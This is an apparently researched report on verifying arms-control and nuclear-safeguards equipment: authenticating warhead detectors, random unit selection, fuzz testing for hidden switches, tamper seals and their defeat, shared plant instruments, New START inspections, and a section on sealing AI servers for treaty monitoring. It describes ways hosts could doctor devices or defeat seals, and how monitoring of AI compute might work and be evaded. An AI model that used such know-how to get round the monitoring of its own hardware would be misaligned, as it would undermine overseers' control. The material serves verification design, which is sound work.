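*Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes the methods that American laboratories had in mind for Mayak. The host first hands over drawings, parts lists and source code, and the monitor compares them with the device, preferably with the help of photographs of every circuit board. The installed program may have come from different source code, so the monitor also compiles the supplied code, using the same compiler and instructions as the host, and checks that the result is identical to the installed program. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel et al., 2016) points out that unwanted functions can also enter the hardware at any stage between the written requirements and the finished chip, so the monitor has to check the intermediate stages too.

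The next step is to test the device with reference sources, pieces of radioactive material that the monitor has measured on its own equipment. If a source contains too little plutonium, the light should turn red. These tests involve nothing secret, so the device can run in an open mode that displays the actual numbers. A doctored device may still pass, because its hidden switch may respond only to a radio signal or a particular date. Shielding around the barrier helps by blocking signals in both directions.

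Realistic tests are hard to arrange, however. According to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), these tests would require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside the host's building. The Los Alamos group found it difficult to imagine how anyone could place a reference item in the device without the host knowing which item it was. A generator that imitates the detector's electrical pulses would avoid the need for plutonium but leave the detector untested.

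Kouzes and Fuller considered random selection perhaps the most powerful method. The monitor takes duplicates home, where its engineers can trace signals for weeks or cut the chips open. They can't do this to the unit that measured the warhead. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues assume in *Defining the Questions* that equipment that has recorded classified data will never leave the host country and that the monitor will never analyse it. The monitor therefore learns about the measuring unit largely from its duplicates.

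Between visits, the monitor seals the device, the spares and the reference sources. If a camera also watches the seal, the host has to defeat both at the same time. A later section covers how well seals work in practice.

### Both sides want to be last

The host has to certify the device before it goes near a warhead, which may involve opening it and examining the circuits. If the monitor has already authenticated the device, the host can undo that work in a few hours alone with it. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls certification a prime opportunity for tampering. If the host certifies the device first, the monitor could add a hidden transmitter after the host's last inspection.

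MacArthur and colleagues proposed a procedure that would satisfy both sides at once:

1. The parties design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host certifies several units.
3. The monitor randomly picks one unit for the measurement and at least one to take home. The rest go into storage under both parties' seals.
4. The monitor's engineers examine the units they took home.
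5. The parties jointly test the unit chosen for the measurement.
6. They measure the warhead with it.

The host has private access to every unit, but only before it knows which one the monitor will use. Once the monitor selects a unit, it has to keep that unit under watch or seal until the measurement. The host gives up little, because it has certified all the units and does not mind which one the monitor picks.

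The proposal assumes that the parties are committed to the agreement, which is awkward because inspections exist largely to guard against a party that isn't. MacArthur and colleagues expect each side to behave partly because it will be the monitor on the next visit, and because either side can veto the device.

### Ten units, one of them doctored

Suppose the host presents ten units and has doctored one. The monitor randomly picks one unit for use and five for teardown, and leaves four in storage. The host has a 10 per cent chance of cheating successfully and a 50 per cent chance of being exposed, provided that teardown always reveals the doctoring. There is a 40 per cent chance that the doctored unit stays in storage, in which case the risk remains for a later visit. If the monitor then randomly picks one of the four stored units for use and another for teardown, the doctored unit is equally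 likely to be picked for either.

Doctoring a second unit does not help the host. It doubles the chance that a doctored unit goes into use, to 2/10, but the other one must then be among the four in storage and not the five on the bench, which has a probability of 4/9. The product is about 9 per cent. The host's chances keep falling as it doctors more:

| Units doctored, out of ten | Chance that one is in use and none goes to teardown |
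|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 6 or more | 0 |

If the host doctors all ten units, the one in use and the five on the bench are all doctored whatever the draw, so the outcome depends only on the quality of the teardown. Let q be the chance that an examination exposes a doctored unit. If the five examinations are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^5, which is 3 per cent when q is 50 per cent and 59 per cent when q is 10 per cent. If q is below about 37 per cent, the host does better to doctor all ten units than to doctor one. Assuming independence probably understates the chance that all five examinations fail, because an examiner who misses a trick in one unit is likely to miss it in the other four.

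Teardown must therefore be able to detect any change that could alter the light. A replaced program is fairly easy to find by comparing hashes, and an X-ray can show an extra component on a circuit board, but a few transistors added inside a chip are much harder to find. Comparing the units with one another won't reveal tampering if the host has altered them all in the same way, so the monitor also needs a trusted design or reference copy.

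Random selection can also protect the host. In a version that Kowitt and colleagues describe, the monitor supplies n units, and the host destroys all but two while checking them. The remaining two are used interchangeably in the inspection. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance of an undetected substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or 1 in 45 for ten units, which is the chance that two doctored units both survive. A single doctored unit would have a 1 in 5 chance of surviving, so the 1 in 45 figure applies only if cheating requires both remaining units to be doctored.

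These calculations assume that the units are drawn honestly. At a workshop that Hauck and colleagues held at Los Alamos in May 2010, the organisational psychologist Todd Conklin compared inspectors to a magician's audience. A fire alarm or a medical emergency could distract them while someone swaps the chosen unit for another. The host could also influence which unit they choose, perhaps by making one easier to reach and giving them little time. Hauck and colleagues recommend putting each unit into a tamper-indicating enclosure as soon as the inspectors select it. Using dice to select the units would prevent the host from influencing the choice, but it wouldn't prevent a swap.

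### Exercises between friendly states

The United Kingdom and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007, the first such project between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons. Kütt and Glaser describe two prototypes. The first detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for the material in a weapon, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Both countries' engineers could study the whole design, and the project published its software and circuit diagrams.

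The two countries also rehearsed inspection visits in Norway in June 2009 and again in 2010. According to the United Kingdom-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015), the 2010 exercise showed that the host's security and safety rules have to shape the equipment and procedures from the start. In December 2011 the partners discussed the work in London with representatives of the United States and 12 states without nuclear weapons. The participants agreed that equipment and procedures everyone could trust still needed major development.

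In 2015 the United States and Sweden joined them in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes the partnership's first joint exercise, a role-play of an inspection. The partnership turned to equipment in June 2022, with a demonstration at the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Y-12 was the host, and one of the other countries supplied the equipment, a Sandia-developed electronic seal with a fibre-optic loop. The partners wanted to learn how the plant's certification procedures would affect the inspectors' trust in the hardware, the software and the resulting data.

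The demonstration took place in a real weapons plant under realistic restrictions, which a laboratory test cannot offer, but it was otherwise an easy case. A seal reveals far less than a warhead detector, and Y-12 had little reason to fear a device that an American laboratory had designed. In 2024, Vavrek and colleagues listed the demonstration among recent work but still described authentication as an open problem. The partnership has since tried a harder arrangement, continuous site monitoring, in an exercise at a disused Sandia facility that served as a mock weapons plant. About 40 people took part, according to Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024).

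### Testing a detector with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues tested a way to find hidden switches without taking the device apart. They adapted fuzz testing, in which programmers feed random inputs to software to see whether it fails. Before the host receives a detector, the inspector records the spectrum of a small radioactive source many times, using secret settings chosen at random each time. After the inspection, the inspector repeats the measurements with the same settings in the same order. If nobody has tampered with the detector, the two sets of spectra should agree.

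Two radiation measurements never agree exactly, because radioactive decay is random. For each of 1,024 energy channels, the team therefore squared the difference between the two counts and divided the result by their sum, then averaged across the channels. Chance alone gives an average of about 1. Counts of 100 and 110 in a channel contribute about 0.5, which chance can easily explain, but counts of 1,000 and 1,100 contribute 4.8. A stronger source or a longer measurement raises the counts, which makes a 10 per cent change easier to detect.

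The detector was a block of sodium iodide, a crystal that gives off light when gamma rays strike it. Sandia has used the same material in a well-known warhead detector. For each set of measurements, the team recorded the radiation from a caesium-137 source 100 times, for 30 seconds each. They tried two kinds of tampering:

- **A clock trigger.** Between 2 and 3 p.m., the time of the imagined inspection, the altered software duplicated a tenth of the gamma-ray counts. This would hide the removal of about a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material. The inspector's random settings included the computer's clock, which ranged from 1 to 4 p.m., so about a third of the tests fell in that hour. Of the 100 comparisons, 38 exceeded the alarm threshold of 2. With untampered software, none did.
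- **A count trigger.** The software added or removed counts to bring the total close to the value expected from a genuine warhead. The random settings changed the totals, and the software's attempts to correct them gave it away. In this case 70 of the 100 comparisons exceeded a threshold of 4. The team had raised the threshold because the detector drifted, probably with changes in its surroundings, and even so the first measurement with untampered software set off a false alarm.

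In both cases the tampering altered a common software library while the program was running, so a hash of the analysis program would not have revealed it.

A better-designed switch could escape detection. If the software cheated only when it detected plutonium, tests with caesium would never trigger it, as Vavrek and colleagues concede. A switch might also need several settings at once, for example four, each within a particular tenth of its range. Only one random test in 10,000 would then trigger it, and 100 tests would have only a 1 per cent chance of doing so.

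A more basic difficulty is that an information barrier typically shows only one to six bits, whereas the experiment compared 1,024 channels, so there is very little to compare. An open mode would show more, but a doctored device could detect that mode and give correct readings in it. The method therefore suits an ordinary radiation detector better than the kind of device a host would allow near a warhead.

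It also had a practical drawback, because once the detector has left the inspector's hands, nobody can make new baseline measurements to guard against a newly discovered trick. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) addressed this by comparing the returned detector with a different one that had stayed in the laboratory. The experiment used three detectors from two manufacturers, and at least one detector was made in 1985 or earlier. Untampered pairs typically scored between 3 and 15, so a simple threshold no longer worked. But when the researchers plotted the scores against one of the settings, they could clearly pick out the tampered measurements by eye. The tampering duplicated half of the counts, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would catch the 10 per cent change in the earlier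 experiment.

### Why nobody can prove a modern chip clean

Tests can miss a hidden switch, and looking inside the chip does not rule one out either. Kowitt and colleagues, citing a 2015 review of warhead verification systems by Yan and Glaser, write that current techniques cannot confirm that a digital chip with millions of transistors contains no undeclared circuits. The chip's features may be only about 50 nanometres across, too small for the X-ray imaging they consider.

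Other specialists have not promised certainty either. In 2001 Kouzes and Fuller proposed five levels of authentication, the highest of which was the most a monitor could economically achieve. Kütt and Glaser reported in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a barrier that an inspector would trust and a host would allow near classified items. Glaser also co-wrote the review, so the 2019 paper is only partly independent support for it.

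The finding is limited to the inspection tools available and to chips of a certain complexity, so it may still be possible to check a device with fewer and larger parts. It applies more strongly to the AI chips covered in a later section, because current processors have billions of transistors.

### Old processors and simple circuits

Designers of information barriers have praised simplicity for decades but have not achieved much of it. According to Kütt and Glaser, the American system built for talks with Russia and the IAEA contained five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead used the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, and based their own barrier on an Apple IIe home computer.

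They give two reasons to trust a chip as old as the 6502. It has so little computing power that hiding a program in it would be extremely difficult. It is also implausible that anyone in the 1970s sabotaged a home-computer processor to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet designed. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and mapped its entire circuit, and one group has built a working replica from individual transistors.

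The old computer was fast enough for the job. It recorded 262,144 gamma rays per measurement, sorted them into 12 broad energy bands and compared the totals with a stored template. In tests with small radioactive sources, it could detect subtle differences in two to three minutes.

The processor's age is a reason to trust its design, but not the particular chip in the box. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and a host could hide a modern circuit in an old-looking package. The monitor would still need to select chips at random and take them apart, although an examiner has a realistic chance of checking about 4,000 large transistors. The prototype also has two new circuit boards and new software. Kowitt and colleagues object that vintage computers only reduce the problem, because someone still has to authenticate the stored program.

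Their own device runs no software. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, each around a centimetre in size and easy to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them handle the detector's raw signal. The device sends a beam of neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time windows. Slower neutrons have less energy and arrive later, so each window corresponds to a range of energies. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly in one window but not in the other, so the ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. The beam also passes through a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness, so that inspectors cannot work out the object's design from the counts.

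In the test, the ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a fake made of depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The objects were thin plates, and the team has not yet tested whether the device would detect a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The team's argument that the device is easier to authenticate also covers only the circuit board. The detector, power supply, cables and neutron generator would need separate checks, and someone could still tamper with a component at the factory.

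### Building it together

Joint design reduces the problem in another way, because neither side has to accept a component it does not understand. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, ten of which serve both authentication and certification. Simple circuits and complete documentation, for example, help the host look for leaks and the monitor look for hidden switches. Hauck and colleagues warn that such cooperation takes patience, time and money, and in 2012 the Los Alamos group could cite only a partial demonstration of it. The finished units still need guarding, since either party could alter one if left alone with it.

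Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, suggest dividing the device into modules, so that a party can supply the modules that matter most to it and the other party can still trust them. They believe this could work even with complex programmable parts, which make authentication harder. The approach resembles Simmons's chain of signing units for seismic sensors.

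Another approach is to avoid storing secret information in the machine. Marleau (2025), in the final report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, describes two devices that compare a pair of objects directly. The objects stand on opposite sides of a single detector surrounded by a rotating mask. One half of the mask has openings where the other half is solid, so it lets through from one object whatever it blocks from the other. As the mask turns, the total count rises and falls if the objects differ and stays constant, apart from random noise, if they are identical. The machine stores no template, so inspectors may be able to examine it before and after the measurement.

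In laboratory trials, Sandia moved pairs of radioactive sources in circles to imitate ring-shaped objects. The circles in some pairs had equal radii, while in others the radii differed by 2 centimetres. The devices told the equal pairs from the unequal ones about as well as the modelling had predicted. The electronics were a simple counter with an upper and a lower alarm.

Two identical dummies would also pass, so the monitor first needs one warhead that it has reason to believe is genuine. It can then compare a second warhead with that one, a third with the second, and so on. The devices also leak a little information, because the total count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask pass the detector. Over many measurements, these fluctuations could reveal something about the warhead's design. In the proposed procedure, inspectors therefore do not see the count while a warhead is in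 place, only whether an alarm has gone off.

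## Seals and taps on nuclear plant operators' own instruments

Test-ban engineers and warhead inspectors leave equipment unattended with the host and rely on seals to show whether anyone has opened it. Inspectors of civil nuclear plants have done the same since the 1960s. The IAEA reports that its inspectors verified 27,900 seals in 2021, on nuclear material, plant equipment and the agency's own instruments. The agency has also had to decide how far it can rely on instruments that belong to the plant operator. Of the arms control cases, this is the closest to an auditor relying on an AI developer's own computers.

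### What a seal does

A seal shows whether someone has opened an enclosure, but it does not keep anyone out. Anyone with a wire cutter can remove the IAEA's traditional metal seal. A seal therefore needs a unique identity, so that the host cannot replace it with a new one, and a closure that nobody can undo and redo without leaving a trace. Inspectors also need a record of the seal's original state to tell whether an intact seal is the one the agency attached.

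An intact seal is of little use if someone has cut through the back of the box. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* therefore treats the container, the wire and the seal as one system, and inspectors have to examine all three. For some containers, they use a laser scanner to map the cracks, pits and dents in the surface, so that a later scan would show whether someone had cut the container and welded it shut.

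The metal seal is a copper and brass cap that snaps shut over the ends of a wire loop. Random scratches and smears of solder on its inside surface identify it. Later, an inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the marks with images from its installation. The seal is cheap and quick to attach, but the comparison is laborious, and nobody knows the result until the seal reaches headquarters. In 2022 the IAEA presented a replacement made of aluminium and polycarbonate, with patterns etched into its parts, which an inspector can check on the spot with a hand-held reader. The agency plans eventually to replace all the copper and brass seals with it.

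The COBRA seal uses a bundle of plastic optical fibres instead of wire. Closing the seal fixes the fibre ends in a random pattern, which shows when the inspector shines a light into the loop. A camera records the pattern at installation. On later visits, the inspector photographs it again and compares the two pictures without removing the seal. Metal particles in the plastic body form a second random pattern. For underwater lids, the agency uses bolts containing randomly arranged metal discs, which inspectors read with ultrasound.

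The EOSS, an electronic seal, sends a laser pulse round a fibre loop about eight times a second and records when the loop is opened and for how long. It is reusable, and inspectors can read it remotely. Switches in the housing detect anyone opening it, and a lining of very fine wires detects drilling. When the seal detects tampering, it erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its data. A back-up battery that lasts about ten years ensures it always has enough power to do this.

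### How seals fared in tests

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne National Laboratory, that tried to defeat seals. Defeating a seal means opening it and leaving a seal in place that passes the usual inspection. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covers 94 seals, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers 198 more. According to Los Alamos, the team took between three seconds and two hours to defeat each seal, and four minutes on average. In a 2006 Los Alamos article, Johnston reported that the team had analysed hundreds of seals and could defeat all of them with tools and supplies available to almost anyone.

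Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but on average an extra dollar added less than a second to the time the team needed to defeat a seal.

About 19 per cent of the seals the team studied in detail had a role in nuclear safeguards. The four-minute average covers many kinds of seal, including simple mechanical ones, so it does not show how long it would take to defeat the EOSS or any other IAEA seal. The IAEA also has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises. Still, a seal's price was only weakly related to the time needed to defeat it, which is a good reason not to assume that an expensive electronic seal is secure.

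*Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) recommended better seals, more attention to dishonest insiders, and adversarial assessments, in which testers look for ways to cheat. It also urged people to recognize how much international safeguards differ from domestic security. A company that guards its own warehouse worries about thieves and a few dishonest employees, but international inspectors have to consider that the owner may be cheating, with the whole staff to help and months to prepare.

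In most of the Los Alamos attacks, the team opened the seal, closed it again and repaired any damage. A seal that erases its secret key when opened should be harder to beat this way, because the attacker would have to restore a key that is no longer in the seal.

### Why inspection matters as much as the seal

Even a good passive seal reveals tampering only when someone examines it. Suppose a host opens one of 200 sealed containers and repairs the seal. If inspectors examine 50 seals chosen at random, and notice a repair 60 per cent of the time when they examine the repaired seal, their chance of catching the host is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. With a seal whose repair they always notice, the chance rises to 25 per cent. If they instead keep the old seals and examine all 200, the chance is 60 per cent.

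However, more inspection is expensive. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, call for systematic and random checks of every surface that is meant to show tampering. Inspectors may need scaffolding to reach some of these surfaces, and plant staff have to leave their work to escort them. In one plant, the builders had left long cables unprotected between the sensors and the electronics that digitised the readings. Workers later had to fit several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes, which cost far more than it would have during construction. Inspectors then had to check the conduit and boxes too. Placing the electronics closer to the sensors would have avoided much of this work.

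### Rules for sharing an operator's instruments

A modern nuclear plant already has many scales, pressure gauges and radiation detectors that belong to the operator. Sharing them with inspectors would save money and reduce the inspectors' exposure to radiation, and some plants have no room for a second set. Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* that the IAEA's workload is growing faster than its budget. The agency's standard safeguards agreement also requires it to avoid unnecessary duplication.

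In return, the operator has to give up much of its control over the shared equipment. The agency's deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement, after specialists have looked for weaknesses in the system as the parties will use it. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, and Tolk's 2008 paper describe the main conditions:

- The equipment stays under an IAEA seal or a common one, and the operator may open it only when an inspector is present.
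- The IAEA approves and installs every upgrade and software patch.
- Sensors, stored keys and cables that carry unsigned data all sit inside tamper-indicating enclosures or conduit.
- The operator may have to make its declaration before it sees the data, and it may never see some of them.

The last condition exists because every measurement has some error. Suppose a cylinder leaves the plant with 1,500.0 kg of uranium compound, but the shared scale reads 1,500.8 kg. An operator that sees the reading first can declare 1,500.8 kg. The declaration then matches the scale, and 0.8 kg that never left the plant is no longer on its books. The gain from one cylinder is small, but the operator could do this whenever the error was in its favour.

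Tolk and Zendel assume an adversary that knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret keys, and has probably obtained a copy to practise on. It can reach every cable outside the enclosures and make exact counterfeits of any enclosures it damages. Operators often ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would, in many cases, let operators alter the equipment or the data, and nobody could then call the agency's conclusions independent. An agency whose equipment lacks adequate protection cannot say whether a host has ever tampered with it.

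### Copying the signal near the sensor

Few instruments already installed in a plant can meet these conditions. Euratom, which carries out nuclear inspections for the European Union, worked with Sandia and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on a less demanding arrangement called "branching". The operator keeps its instrument, and a small box near the sensor copies the signal for the inspector. The box signs the copy before the operator's main computer can change it. A later section covers optical splitters, which copy data-centre traffic in a similar way.

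The partners called their version the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS). Ross, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Process Monitoring Through Enhanced Data Authentication*, describe a first demonstration in April 2010 at the Joint Research Centre's site in Ispra, Italy, with a scale, a pressure sensor and a laser range finder. Like Simmons, they preferred public-key signatures, which the operator can check but not forge. The later prototype, described by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, works as follows:

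1. The operator's signal wires run straight through a plastic box about the size of a bar of soap. A circuit inside senses the data on them, and an isolation barrier prevents anything from flowing back.
2. A small computer in the box groups the data into packets and adds the time to each.
3. It signs and encrypts each packet and sends it to the inspector's computer.
4. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages, so that the inspector can distinguish an idle scale from a dead box.

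The prototype generated its own key pair and sent the public key to the inspector's computer when the two machines connected. The inspector therefore still needs a way to check that the right box is at the other end of the cable.

Inspectors want a complete and accurate copy of the instrument data, while operators want a guarantee that the EDAS box can never disturb their equipment, and these requirements sometimes conflict. Because the box may only receive data, it cannot request a garbled message again. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, calculated that the box could in theory misread a bit and turn a P in a barcode into a Q, though months of testing never produced such an error. The operator must also be able to unplug the box and reconnect its own cable at any time, which the 2014 prototype could not detect. Thomas (2016), in *Function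 and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*, lists a detector for disconnected cables among the main components but leaves a tamper-indicating enclosure for the box to future work.

### Nine months at Springfields

The field trial ran from March to November 2015 at Springfields, a Westinghouse nuclear fuel factory near Preston in England. The team chose a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making nuclear fuel, enter and leave. One box copied the output of the operator's barcode scanner, and another copied the output of its scale. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, reports that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with its work.

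The two boxes together copied 1,361 events without an error. A true error rate above about 0.2 per cent would probably have produced at least one error, by the sampling formula from the first section. The trial is good evidence that the boxes copy reliably, but it did not test whether the weights were right. The team compared the inspector's copy with the operator's records, so a false weight would have appeared in both and counted as a success.

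The team and the operator agreed to place the branch point after the weighing terminal, which continuously receives readings from the scale. The box received a weight only when the operator's system requested one from the terminal. Some of the operator's equipment therefore handled the data before the box signed them, and the operator's system determined when weights were recorded.

The data were more informative together than separately. A single weight does not show whether a cylinder is arriving or leaving, or whether it is full, but the same barcodes reappear over several months. If a cylinder weighs 14 tonnes once and 2 tonnes the next time, about 12 tonnes of its contents have presumably stayed in the plant. An inspector can therefore estimate how much material the plant processes and infer which cylinders are inside. The team warned that an operator might consider such totals sensitive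 even if it did not mind sharing each reading.

### When the sensor itself is wrong

A signed reading from the box will still be wrong if the scale is badly calibrated or a cylinder carries another cylinder's barcode. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in their plan for the trial that an inspector might not even know what was on the scale. The operator could also use the instrument in an unexpected way. In *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues give the deliberately exaggerated example of an operator that reads "on" as "off", so that an inspector who received a perfect copy of the data would misunderstand all of it.

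Branching also covers only the instruments that have a box. It would miss a cylinder that left through another gate.

*Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Joint Use Safeguards Applications* (Poland, Drayer and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar device from Savannah River National Laboratory. According to the paper, full assurance would ideally require authenticating the sensor too, and enclosing it and its cables. Those steps amount to following the joint-use rules, with all their drawbacks. The alternative is to compare the operator's readings with independent ones. For example, the IAEA can weigh uranium cylinders with its own load cells. Thomas recommends EDAS as a complement to independent instruments, not a replacement.

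### Iran after the cameras came down

Seals and cameras let inspectors keep relying on earlier measurements. If they measured a container's contents in March and find its seal intact in June, they don't need to measure them again. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge, and it is hard to restore after a break. Georgia Tech gives the example of North Korea, which expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009. Other countries now have to monitor its nuclear programme from outside, using satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data.

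In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras, some of which had recorded workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. But they no longer had a record of how many centrifuges Iran was building, and counting the machines at known sites could not reveal any stored elsewhere.

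That gap was still open in June 2025, when military attacks hit several Iranian nuclear facilities and the agency lost track of the uranium as well. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but still needed access to the damaged ones and to the stocks of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency asked Iran for a special report on that uranium, according to a February report by the IAEA (2026). On 29 January 2026, the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Iran replied on 2 February that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable, according to a later report by the IAEA (2026).

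The 2022 removal made the loss of the uranium records more serious, though it did not cause the loss. Without a reliable count of centrifuges, it is harder to rule out a hidden plant that could enrich the missing uranium further. The agency did not allege diversion in its warning. After a long enough gap, a monitor may be unable to clear even a host that has done nothing wrong.

### Sealing AI servers

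A gap in AI records could be even harder to close. Inspectors who regain access can weigh a uranium cylinder again, but a chip that ran a forbidden computation last month may hold no trace of it. Proposals for AI therefore try to prevent gaps by protecting the hardware continuously. The simplest is to seal server cases or whole racks, so that an inspector can see whether anyone has replaced a chip or disconnected a meter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further and proposes a secure enclosure that protects both the AI chip and a second processor that monitors its use. The housing of the EOSS seal is a similar enclosure on a smaller scale.

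If the processor signs its records inside the enclosure, the monitor does not have to protect the rest of the data centre's cables and disks. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one nuclear installation that already sends signed data over the host country's network and stores them on the host's computers.

AI servers are harder to enclose than a fist-sized seal. They use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so power cables and cooling have to pass through the casing. They also break down. If one in 20 servers needed repair each year, a data centre with 10,000 sealed servers would need about ten supervised openings a week under the IAEA's joint-use rules. Those rules would also require the monitor to approve every software patch, which few developers would welcome.

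A capable state could probably defeat any one kind of seal eventually. Johnston's team defeated seals with ordinary tools, and the adversary Tolk and Zendel imagine has a country's factories and laboratories. As with a warhead detector, inspectors may not be able to take the equipment apart afterwards, because a developer would be unlikely to let them take away a server that has held its model weights. For such cases, *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007) advises using the best possible seals.

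*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Their independence is important because a camera pointed at a sealed rack adds much more protection than a second seal of the same model.

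## New START: declarations tested by inspection

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026. Most of the evidence used to verify compliance was each country's own statements about its missiles, bombers and warheads, and instruments played only a small part. Inspectors checked a few of these statements in person, and satellites provided a partial check on the others.

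Each country could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and could own up to 800 launchers and bombers in total. A missile's warhead count was the number of re-entry vehicles on it, the shells that each protect one warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. A bomber counted as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20. The negotiators chose this figure because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an actual count would have been zero. Warheads in storage did not count. Even an accurate total therefore revealed little about how many weapons a country could load in a crisis.

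### What each side declared

Both countries declared the numbers, types and locations of their weapons in a shared database, which they updated every six months. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each update gave the total number of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number of warheads on the missiles at each base.

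Between updates, the two sides sent each other notifications. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the American government prepared for the Senate, describes the main ones. A country that took a missile out of its launcher, even for maintenance, had five days to report it. Each country also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. By 1 February 2023, the two countries had exchanged 25,449 notifications, about six a day, and had carried out 328 on-site inspections.

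Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host applied the identifier with its own technology and chose its size, but could not change the identifier afterwards. The identifiers made the database easier to test. If an inspector read a number at a base where the database did not list it, the host had made a mistake or was hiding something. However, a host could put the same number on two missiles, and inspectors would discover this only if they saw both.

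The two countries also exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Each side shared data from the same number of launches, up to five a year. Telemetry shows how a missile performs, and the treaty did not restrict new types of missile, so the exchange had little bearing on the three limits. The Arms Control Association describes it as a measure to promote openness.

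### One inspection, step by step

Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places such as storage and repair sites. An earlier treaty, START I, had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that a Type One visit combined two kinds of START I inspection. At that rate, the two countries could have made about 328 inspections between February 2011 and March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the visits, and they evidently used almost their full quota.

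A Type One inspection of a missile went roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors flew to a "point of entry", an agreed airport, and named the base they wanted to see within four hours of landing.
2. Within the next hour, the host had to stop moving missiles, mobile launchers and large containers out of the base. It also could not start any work to add or remove re-entry vehicles.
3. The host declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile at the base.
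4. The inspectors chose one of those missiles.
5. The host's staff prepared the front of the missile for viewing, usually out of the inspectors' sight, and could put a cover over each re-entry vehicle. If they did this in a closed room, the inspectors first checked it for spare re-entry vehicles and then watched or sealed the exits.
6. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from a distance of no more than five metres.
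7. The inspectors compared their count with the number declared for that missile. They could then search the room or vehicle for any re-entry vehicle that the staff had removed.

The covers worked like an information barrier without electronics, because inspectors learned the number of re-entry vehicles but not their exact shape.

The order of steps 3 and 4 served the same purpose as a cryptographic commitment, because the host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which missile the inspectors would choose. But it already knew which base they had chosen, so a host with extra warheads there could have declared them truthfully and passed the count. The base's total would then have differed from the one in the last six-monthly update, and the host would have had to explain what had changed.

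### Who supplied the equipment

The inspectors' own kit was modest. It included tape measures, ten torches, 100 tamper-proof seals and, as Dumbacher (2026), in *Nukes Without Limits?*, notes, two rolls of adhesive tape. The host could impound any item that it thought could do something unrelated to the inspection. Of the more capable instruments, it supplied some and operated others:

| Equipment | Supplier | Operator | Main check by the inspectors |
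|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron detector | Monitor, unless both sides agreed to use the host's | Host's escort | Test with a neutron source |
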